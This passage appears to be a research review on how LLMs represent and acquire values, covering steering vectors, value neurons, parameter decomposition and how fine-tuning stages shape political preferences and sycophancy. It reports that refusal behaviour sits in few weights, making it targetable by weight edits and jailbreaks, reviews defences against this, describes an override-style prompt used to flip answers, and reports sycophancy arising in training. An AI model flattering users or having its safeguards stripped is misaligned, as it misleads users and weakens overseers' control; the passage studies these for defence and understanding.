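A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Earlier researchers had found that reliability varied widely between behaviours, and Braun looked for the cause using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The best explanation lay in the examples used to compute each vector. With paired examples, the difference in means equals the average of the differences within the pairs. When those differences point the same way, their average represents all of them. But if one difference is $(1, 0)$ and another is $(-1, 0.2)$, the average is $(0, 0.1)$, which is at right angles to the first and has a cosine of only 0.2 with the second.

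Braun found that vectors steered more reliably when the individual differences were more similar to one another, and when the two kinds of example were further apart along the resulting direction. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line is too simple a description of how the model represents the behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reached a compatible result for the Big Five personality traits. Its directions worked well for detecting traits, but their effect when used for steering depended strongly on the context. Each direction averaged over many questionnaire items and characters, and the researchers suspect that such an average personality may not correspond to much in the model.

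Steering a model away from a value is less predictable than steering it towards one. In Sun and Zhang's games, subtracting up to twice the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more than that made its offers more generous again. Very strong steering in either direction also made the model give reasons that didn't match its choices and occasionally switch between English and Chinese. The reversal may therefore have more to do with activations that the model never normally produces than with altruism. The weaker effect at moderate strengths is more informative, because it suggests that the network doesn't represent selfishness simply as the opposite of altruism.

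Supporters of steering point out that Braun's two measures use only the training examples, so a researcher can identify many unreliable vectors before using them. They can also argue that a failed vector is weak evidence that the model lacks the value, since the model may encode it in a curved or conditional way.

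## Is a value stored in a few weights or spread across many?

Whatever makes a value last must be in the weights, but a value direction describes activations and doesn't show which weights produce it. Some researchers have found small sets of neurons that shift the values a model expresses, which suggests that values are stored locally. Others have found that some neurons contribute to several values, and that training can move a behaviour from one set of neurons to another.

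### Value neurons

A value neuron is an MLP neuron whose activity depends on which value is in play. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for such neurons using the four broad groups into which Schwartz's theory sorts its values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They gave the model a description of someone who holds a value, or of someone who holds its opposite, told it to adopt that outlook and asked how it would act in an everyday situation. For each neuron they calculated

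$$\delta = p^{+} - p^{-}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the share of prompts describing the value on which the neuron was active, and $p^{-}$ is the share for the opposite. A neuron counted as a value neuron if $\delta$ was above 3 percentage points or below −3. One that was active on 52 per cent of the conservation prompts and 48 per cent of the opposite ones would therefore qualify.

In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer passed this test, or at most 57. Most were in the middle layers, around layer 15. Value neurons were also sparse in three other models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

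Su and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers. They multiplied the activation of each neuron linked to a value by $1 + \gamma\delta$, with $\gamma = 2$, and suppressed the neurons linked to its opposite. This raised the activation of a neuron with a $\delta$ of 0.03 by only 6 per cent. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the value, and the ratings rose steadily as the researchers edited 10, 20 and up to 50 value neurons. Editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

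The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the chosen ones influence the answers. The 0.4 per cent figure is less informative because it depends on the threshold. Su and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 points because text quality had levelled off there while the value ratings were still fairly high. A lower threshold would have produced more value neurons, stronger effects and worse text. They also found the neurons by telling the model which outlook to adopt, which leaves open whether the same neurons carry values that no prompt asks for.

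Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, switched neurons off instead of amplifying them. They studied twelve Chinese social values, such as patriotism, dedication and the rule of law, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read 6,000 dilemmas for each value, along with a choice that upheld it, a choice that violated it and an explanation of why the first was right. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active for each value, rescaled the twelve frequencies to sum to one, and computed their entropy:

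$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{12} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

A neuron equally active for all twelve values has an entropy of about 2.48, while one with 90 per cent of its activity on a single value and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of about 0.56. Hu and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest entropy. Here too the researchers chose the share rather than measuring it, taking 1.5 per cent of all neurons for English text and 2 per cent for Chinese.

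Hu and colleagues set these neurons' activations to zero and asked the models to rate their support for each option in new dilemmas as a percentage. Support for the option that upheld a value usually fell most when they switched off that value's neurons. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern, but a loss of topic knowledge might. Dilemmas about the rule of law contain a lot of legal vocabulary, so a model that can no longer interpret the legal details may support the lawful option less even if the value itself is intact. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have only begun to explore whether the neurons cause value-driven behaviour.

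### Safety behaviour

The best-studied case is safety behaviour, the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that it depends on a small share of a model's weights, and later studies broadly agree. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, cite estimates of less than 1 per cent of all parameters. They also note that the studies disagree about where the important neurons are, with some finding them in the MLPs and others in attention.

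This concentration is a weakness in models with published weights, because anyone who can edit the weights can target the few that matter. Several defences from 2026 therefore try to spread safety behaviour across more of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026) fine-tuned four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters while gradually disabling the neurons most important for refusal, so that the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. They restored the disabled neurons after training. Attacks on individual neurons then became much less effective, as did attacks on the refusal direction, which the training had not targeted.

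The models also became better at resisting ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The average success rate across ten kinds of jailbreak fell from between 42 and 69 per cent, depending on the model, to between 13 and 33 per cent. The models refused only 1 to 4 per cent of harmless requests that contained alarming words, so they did not improve by refusing everything. *NeuronGuard* (2026) and *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) use related training methods to remove the dependence on a few neurons. *NeuronGuard* repeats the search for important neurons during training, because which neurons are important can change as the weights change.

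These defences suggest that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons because of how developers usually train models, and that refusal can also depend on many neurons. If the same is true of other values, the number of neurons a value depends on in one trained model is weak evidence of how a neural network must represent that value.

### Shared neurons

Much of the evidence that values are spread across many weights comes from neurons that serve more than one value. Hu and colleagues found that justice and the rule of law shared many neurons in Mistral-7B, and that switching off the neurons for either strongly affected the other. The two concepts are closely related, so some sharing is expected.

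Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect, which they call value leakage, in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. When they used an existing steering method to move Llama-3-8B towards achievement, it also increased power, stimulation and several other values. Their main measure divides the unwanted rise in a value by the rise that steering directly towards that value can produce. If steering towards achievement raises power by 10 points and steering towards power raises it by 20, the leakage is 0.5.

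They then tried to reduce leakage by editing neurons instead of adding a direction to the whole stream. For each value, they selected the neurons whose write vectors pointed most closely along the value direction or against it. On each input, they strengthened the neurons pushing towards the value and weakened those pushing away from it. Neurons that were inactive in a given context stayed inactive.

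This produced the target value more often than the other methods they tested, for all ten of Schwartz's values, and with much less leakage. The remaining leakage was mostly between related values. Single neurons therefore seem to separate values better than whole directions do, though not completely. The measure counts only increases, so it would miss cases where strengthening one value weakened its opposite.

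Liang and colleagues identified safety neurons separately for each of several languages. Languages with plenty of training data shared many of these neurons, but languages with little data shared fewer, both with English and with one another. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in other languages, though by very different amounts.

Liang and colleagues attribute the variation to the direction of the activations. If a harmful request in a less common language produces the wrong pattern across the safety neurons, amplifying that pattern doesn't correct it. They therefore calculated a low-rank change to the safety neurons' weights that moves the pattern towards the one English requests produce, while changing activations on harmless requests as little as possible. This substantially reduced harmful answers in the less common languages in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.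 Refusal learned mainly in English evidently can't be strengthened equally well in every language by amplifying the same neurons.

A model can also have both shared and specialised neurons. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for both kinds in six models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, separating neurons that matter for culture in general from those that matter for one culture.

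### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on facts challenges localisation in a different way. Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores something by making an edit there, on the natural assumption that this is the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

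Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a network. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then copy the original activations from a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability appear to carry the fact.

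Hase and colleagues then replaced the true answer with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix. They repeated the edit at different layers and compared its success with the tracing results. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

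One reason is that the edit nearly always worked. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This is also the strongest evidence against using edits to locate a fact, because if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success in one place doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as recovering the right answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing results did relate to success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

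These experiments dealt with facts, and values may behave differently. But later studies of value neurons, including one by Su and colleagues, use the same kind of test, in which researchers find some neurons, change them and check whether the answers change. Hase and colleagues point out that this kind of test does not show whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, or whether a change elsewhere would have worked as well.

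### Necessity, sufficiency and storage

A value can depend on a few neurons and still be spread across many. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the total pull towards refusal is at least 5. One large neuron contributes 3 and thirty small neurons contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 6. Without the large neuron, the total is 3 and the model stops refusing, so this neuron is necessary. It is not sufficient, because it contributes only 3. The small neurons contribute the other half, but a search that removes one neuron at a time would miss them all, because removing any one leaves 5.9, so the model still refuses.

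If a researcher doubled the large neuron's output, it could cause a refusal by itself, but only because of the doubling. The researcher could also stop refusals by adding a new neuron that contributes −2, without changing the neurons that produced them. If further training raised each small neuron's contribution to 0.2, they would reach 6 together and the large neuron would no longer be necessary, even though its own weights had not changed. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's defence works in roughly this way.

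Hu and colleagues switched off value neurons, which tested whether a whole set was necessary for the models' usual level of support. Su and colleagues amplified value neurons, which tested whether amplification was enough to change the answers. Neither experiment measured how the value is stored, meaning how the changes training made to produce it are distributed over the weights.

A component can be necessary for a value to take effect without storing any part of it. In the earlier example of the insulting poem, a neuron pushed the model towards refusal when an attention head had marked the person as real. Removing that head would weaken the protection, although the disposition to protect real people is in the neuron's weights.

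### Taking the weights apart

Neurons and attention heads are units of the architecture, and they may not each have a single function after training. Parameter decomposition is a way to look for better units by splitting the weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition and applied it to a small language model.

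The method first writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, so it has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that the network keeps in superposition. Training makes the remainder $\Delta$ small.

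The next requirement is for the model to need only a few subcomponents for any given input. A second neural network assigns each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means that removing some or all of it should leave the output unchanged. Training penalises high importance, with a further penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often, which makes the method less likely to merge unrelated computations into one subcomponent.

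The last step tests whether the supposedly unimportant parts really are unimportant. Leaving aside the remainder, which is always removable, the method replaces the weights with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. It draws some of the multipliers $m_c$ at random and chooses others by searching for the combination that does the most damage. This is the adversarial part.

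Testing combinations matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent writes $(1,0)$ on some input and another writes $(-1,0)$. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output, so the method has to treat both as important. The test also rules out a decomposition that is just a lookup table, with a separate made-up subcomponent for every training example. Such subcomponents could reproduce the model's output when used one at a time, but they would interfere with one another once the search switched several on.

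Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model used about 10,000. Processing an average token required 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed. This is encouraging because other methods that learn a dictionary of parts tend to find more parts as the dictionary grows.

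The decomposition was only approximate. Running the model with just the important subcomponents gave predictions about as good as those the original model made 8 to 12 per cent of the way through its training. In the worst-case test, the divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means no difference, rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations to 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a thorough search can add up tiny effects that never matter in practice.

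#### One part, several heads

The results for attention show that whether a computation is stored in a few places or many depends on the units we count. Several of the model's heads attended to recent tokens. One of them attended mostly to the previous token, and a researcher studying heads might have credited that head alone with the behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, with weight in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. The computation is therefore spread across several heads but uses only two subcomponents. A value's effects could likewise be spread over hundreds of neurons that all belong to a few parts.

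A small set of subcomponents can produce a prediction on its own without fully explaining what the intact model does. When the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket with all the others switched off. The same 14 failed completely once the adversarial search could partly restore the others. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, an explanation that had to withstand the search contained 162 subcomponents.

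The researchers also edited the model by hand. Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the write vector of one subcomponent so that it pushed towards the letter "o", which made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA update trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. One trained on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have its own subcomponents. As with editing facts, changing one part, here one of six, was enough to redirect the behaviour.

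#### Linking weights to features

Scaling this method up is difficult, partly because it judges each part by its effect on the model's final output, which in a large model is many layers away. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed an alternative that uses the activations as a guide. Their method learns a set of activation features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one rank-one weight component. The component operates only when its feature is active:

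$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Here $g_c$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. Training requires $\hat y$ to match the output of the weight matrix itself, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network. Each component then has a description of when it operates, what it reads and what it writes.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a single matrix in each of three models. In the largest, Qwen3-8B, they decomposed the attention output matrix of layer 17 into 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active at a time. To check whether the components were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for components from the adversarial method and 20 per cent by chance.

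They also removed the components that most affected a chosen activation feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. In Qwen3-8B, removing these components was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, whereas the adversarial method did no better than random. Most of the total change still fell on other features. The comparison also involved only one matrix, but Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to decompose a whole network. Cao and colleagues dropped the worst-case test after finding that adding such requirements to related methods had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret in a large model, but it is less certain that the unused ones can be removed in any combination.

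The complete decomposition was performed on GPT-2 small, an older model with about 124 million parameters. In one MLP, a component read features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and passed information to another component, which wrote features for news in general. Finding a similar chain from "this would deceive the user" to "avoid it" would be direct evidence of how the weights implement honesty.

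Nobody has yet published such a chain for a value using either method. Bushnaq and colleagues studied grammar, pronouns, brackets and emoticons, and Cao and colleagues studied repeated names and the meanings of words. The models these methods have fully decomposed are too small to answer most tests of values sensibly. Qwen3-8B can answer them, but the decomposition covers only one of its more than two hundred matrices. Cao and colleagues suggest applying their method to the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned copy. If the fine-tuning had taught a value, this could show which weight components changed to produce it.

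## How does training write values into the weights, and what makes them hold?

Researchers can't yet read a value directly from a model's weights, but they can choose what a model trains on and test how its answers change. Most of this work is on post-training. Pretraining may supply the characters that post-training draws on, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to have the most influence on which values the finished model shows. Later stages can also change those values, but they have little effect with the data that developers usually use.

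### Supervised fine-tuning sets the profile

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training, saving copies along the way. They asked the copies 550 questions on eleven contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. If the average probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 between two copies, the model has drifted by 0.15.

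Two popular supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets changed Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration in different ways, though neither was designed to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a language model. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

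The difference reflects the data. On the test topics, 72.3 per cent of WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 per cent were closer to refusals than to balanced discussion. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take a position. A model trained on those answers may therefore seem even-handed mainly because it has learned to avoid the subject.

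Some evidence suggests that SFT matters as much in far larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored very similarly on safety evaluations to versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. Google DeepMind had not expected this result and does not extend the claim to other model families.

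### Preference data needs a value gap

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no frozen reference copy of the model and trains the model towards a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers.

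The models mostly kept the positions they had learned in SFT. With UltraFeedback, DPO raised support by 0.07 on abortion, 0.02 on immigration and 0.01 on climate action. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, so Bhatia and colleagues go slightly too far in describing the overall drift as minimal to none.

Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually express nearly the same values and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose both answers to a question support immigration and the chosen one is shorter. DPO rewards the difference between the two, so the model learns to be brief, and the support for immigration largely cancels out.

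To test this, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. In the Llama-3-3B model previously trained on WildChat, DPO now raised support for abortion by 0.84 when supporting answers were preferred, and raised opposition by 0.90 when opposing answers were preferred. Preference optimisation can therefore overturn a model's values if the chosen and rejected answers express clearly different values.

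The choice of algorithm still affected how much the models' values drifted. SimPO raised support for abortion by only 0.43 and did not raise opposition at all. PPO barely changed the models trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty, since weakening it allowed more drift. For models trained on Alpaca, however, they report that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. They report identical drifts for Llama and Qwen in that condition, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

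### When sycophancy appears

Sycophancy is an important test case because researchers have usually blamed it on preference optimisation. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences could teach a model to flatter. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked when sycophancy appears in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have published copies from successive training stages.

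They used three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and the second how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. The third measures how far its personal advice protects the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or avoiding direct guidance. These are the average scores of the three models, in per cent:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final model |
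|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Siding with a stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 7.2 points more often after preference optimisation, and OLMo 3 did so 11.7 points more often after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

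Yang and colleagues looked for the source of the sycophancy by measuring how far training examples moved each model's activations along a sycophancy direction found in that model. On average, SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model came from SFT. A high score doesn't establish that an example made the model more sycophantic.

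Human preferences may still have contributed. The chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three models, so preference optimisation favoured it to some extent. Language models that had already gone through preference optimisation also wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data, and the new models may have learned flattery from these examples of good answers. SFT also does not settle every trait. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, the evil answers that steering brought out dropped only in the next stage.

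### Training on a mixture of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the data more tightly. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

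For each pair of groups, half the questions were each reworded in 25 ways and used for training, and the other half were kept for testing. The political data came to 2,500 examples. Eleven versions of it used the same questions but varied the share of examples with the Democratic answer, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points.

They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Unless they were studying an existing preference, they used balanced data in every stage before the last.

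Their agreement score counts the questions on which the model gives the most common answer of group 1 ($n_1$) or group 2 ($n_2$), and ignores answers that match neither:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score compares this with $p$, the share of the data that gave group 1's answer:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

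After SFT on data that was 60 per cent Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B had an agreement score of 0.72. A model would get this score by choosing the Democratic answer to 72 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 28. Amplification is $0.72-0.60=0.12$, so the model was 12 points more one-sided than its data.

On the questions covered in training, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training method. It ranged from 13 to 17 points for SFT, 14 to 18 for SFT followed by DPO, and 0.2 to 8 for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. The highest possible average is 25, because agreement cannot exceed 1. On questions outside the training data, the models' answers moved in the same direction but usually by less than the imbalance in the data. Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added five times as many general-knowledge questions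 to the SFT data, and when they trained all the weights of a smaller model instead of a low-rank update.

#### Why the model becomes more one-sided than its data

One reason is that the test records only the model's most probable answer. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data. A model that learned them perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. That answer would then always be the most probable, so the agreement score would be 1.

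Liu and colleagues also calculated agreement from the full probabilities. Amplification fell, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. They conclude that using the most probable answer does not cause the amplification. However, their second score compares the model with the survey groups, whose answers were often similar. If 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans choose the first of two options, a model that gives that option a probability of 0.6 still gets the maximum score. Some of the remaining amplification may therefore come from the measure.

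DPO has a further reason to amplify. Let $d$ be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of the Democratic answer over the Republican one, compared with the starting model. If a share $p$ of the pairs favour the Democratic answer, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

which is lowest when

$$d=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

DPO pushes a model well past the proportions in the data. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. With 60 per cent Democratic data, the minimum is at a $d$ of about 4.05, which multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that began undecided would then give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.98. Training need not reach this minimum, and the agreement score of Llama-3.1-8B in this case was 0.75.

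When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. They still learned a preference, but amplified it much less.

The models may not have learned opinions in the usual sense. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the training data usually reversed, so more Democratic data produced fewer Democratic answers. Apparently, the models had largely learned which number to give. This weakens any conclusion about values from the experiment, but the experiment still shows how different training methods store and overwrite a learned preference.

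### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B a political preference through SFT and tried to remove it with further training. After a second round of SFT, the model agreed equally with both parties when 40 to 60 per cent of the new data was Democratic, whatever its initial preference. DPO on balanced data left the preference nearly unchanged.

The two training objectives explain the difference. With balanced data, SFT's loss is lowest when both answers are equally likely, wherever the model began. DPO's target is relative to the starting model. When $p$ is 0.5, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is zero, so the best value of $d$ is also zero and the old preference stays. Removing it requires data that favours the other side. A model trained on entirely Republican data remained Republican after DPO on 60 per cent Democratic data, became neutral at 70 per cent and Democratic at 80 per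 cent.

GRPO has a different difficulty, because it learns by comparing the rewards of the model's answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers are Republican when only Democratic answers are rewarded, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model trained on entirely Republican data stayed Republican even after GRPO that rewarded only Democratic answers.

Training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO preserved more of the initial preference than any other sequence. Of the eleven starting points tested in each model, four in Llama, five in Qwen and eight in OLMo never reached equal agreement, whatever data the last stage used. The same sequence had also amplified new data the least. A likely reason is that DPO makes the model confident, so its answers vary too little for GRPO to learn much from them. A method that adds little bias can therefore also be poor at removing existing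 bias.

### Task vectors

Another way to undo training is to subtract it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\tau$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda=0$ gives the original. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction and can remove a behaviour. Adding the task vectors from several fine-tuned models can produce one model that performs all their tasks. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), larger values of $\lambda$ strengthen the new behaviour but risk damaging the model's general abilities.

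A task vector contains everything that training changed, so it doesn't show which weights matter. Scaling it tests whether a behaviour grows gradually as the weights move from their old values to their new ones, but half the change in weights may not necessarily produce half the change in behaviour. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this in image models by replacing each fine-tuned network with a linear approximation. Adding task vectors then worked considerably less well, so adding them also relies on the network's nonlinear behaviour.

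### Same answers, different stability

Liu and colleagues used a task vector in their most informative experiment, which tested how easily models that give similar answers can be made to change them. They made 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different training histories and tried to push each one towards the party its answers matched less. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the closer party that switched to the other party's.

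Some of the pushes left the weights alone. One was an instruction in the prompt to ignore what came before and give the other party's answer. Another was steering. Two others changed the weights, either by halving the last training stage's update ($\lambda=0.5$) or by training the model on 40 examples with the other party's answers. The table gives flip rates in per cent for models with two training stages, grouped by their preference after each stage:

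| First stage, then final | Models | Instruction | Steering | Last update halved | 40 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 3 | 58 | 30 | 7 | 27 |
| Neutral, Democratic | 15 | 39 | 30 | 13 | 29 |
| Neutral, Republican | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 36 |
| Republican, Republican | 23 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Democratic, Democratic | 20 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Republican, Democratic | 8 | 2 | 5 | 59 | 37 |
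| Democratic, Republican | 9 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 35 |

The instruction flipped 58 per cent of answers in models that were neutral throughout, but only 2 per cent in models that were Republican after both stages. The 58 per cent figure is an average of only three models, whose rates were 26, 65 and 83 per cent. The broader pattern is more secure, since in all three base models instructions had more effect on average when the first stage had left the model neutral.

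Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily a prompt changes them. The instruction flipped 39 per cent of answers in Democratic models that had started neutral and 2 per cent in those that had started Republican. The gap remained when the second training stage for both groups was SFT on mostly Democratic data: the rates were then 19 and 1 per cent.

Surprisingly, early Republican training makes a model's later Democratic answers more resistant to a prompt. This may be because one-sided data teaches the model that the question alone determines the answer, so it learns to ignore the surrounding text. Balanced data can't teach this because it pairs the same question with both answers. If this explanation is right, the first stage of training affects how much the model relies on context, and the resistance isn't specific to one value.

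Halving the last update produced almost the opposite ranking. Instructions had hardly affected models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, but halving the update flipped 59 per cent of their answers. It flipped none in models that were Republican after both stages. The rate was 94 per cent when DPO had caused the reversal and 38 per cent when SFT had, which fits with DPO leaving more of the old preference in place.

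This result partly follows from the method. Halving an update moves a model back towards its state before that update, so it is unlikely to flip an answer on which both stages agree. Suppose the first stage gives the Republican answer a lead of 3 and the second shifts the model by 4 towards the Democratic answer, which then wins by 1. Halving that shift to 2 would make the Republican answer win by 1. If the second stage had instead added 1 to the Republican lead, halving that addition would still leave a lead of 3.5.

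Training on 40 new examples is a fairer test because it doesn't use the model's own history. This training flipped 37 per cent of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 20 per cent in models that had stayed Republican. Among models with three training stages, the rates were 83 and 25 per cent. So a preference that replaced an earlier one does seem easier to train away, even when it resists prompting well.

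### Passing preferences to another model

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this also passes on preferences when the answers contain no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teacher models that favoured opposite groups and had them answer questions about ambiguous sentences, exam subjects and school arithmetic. They then trained three smaller student models on these answers and gave the students the opinion survey.

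On average, students of opposite teachers differed in the expected direction, whichever type of question they had trained on, but the differences were small. On the covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on average, while the students' were 3.6 points apart for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.6 for OLMo-2-1B.

The teachers' preference for certain option numbers may explain some of this. On the ambiguous sentences, which had numbered options, two opposite teachers could differ by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". A student could copy that habit and carry it into the survey. But the students' preferences also shifted after training on exam questions, where the teachers chose each letter at similar rates, and on arithmetic, where the answers were written out in full. Opinion training changes weights that the teacher also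 uses for other tasks, so it may leave small traces in all its answers, which the student then learns to reproduce.

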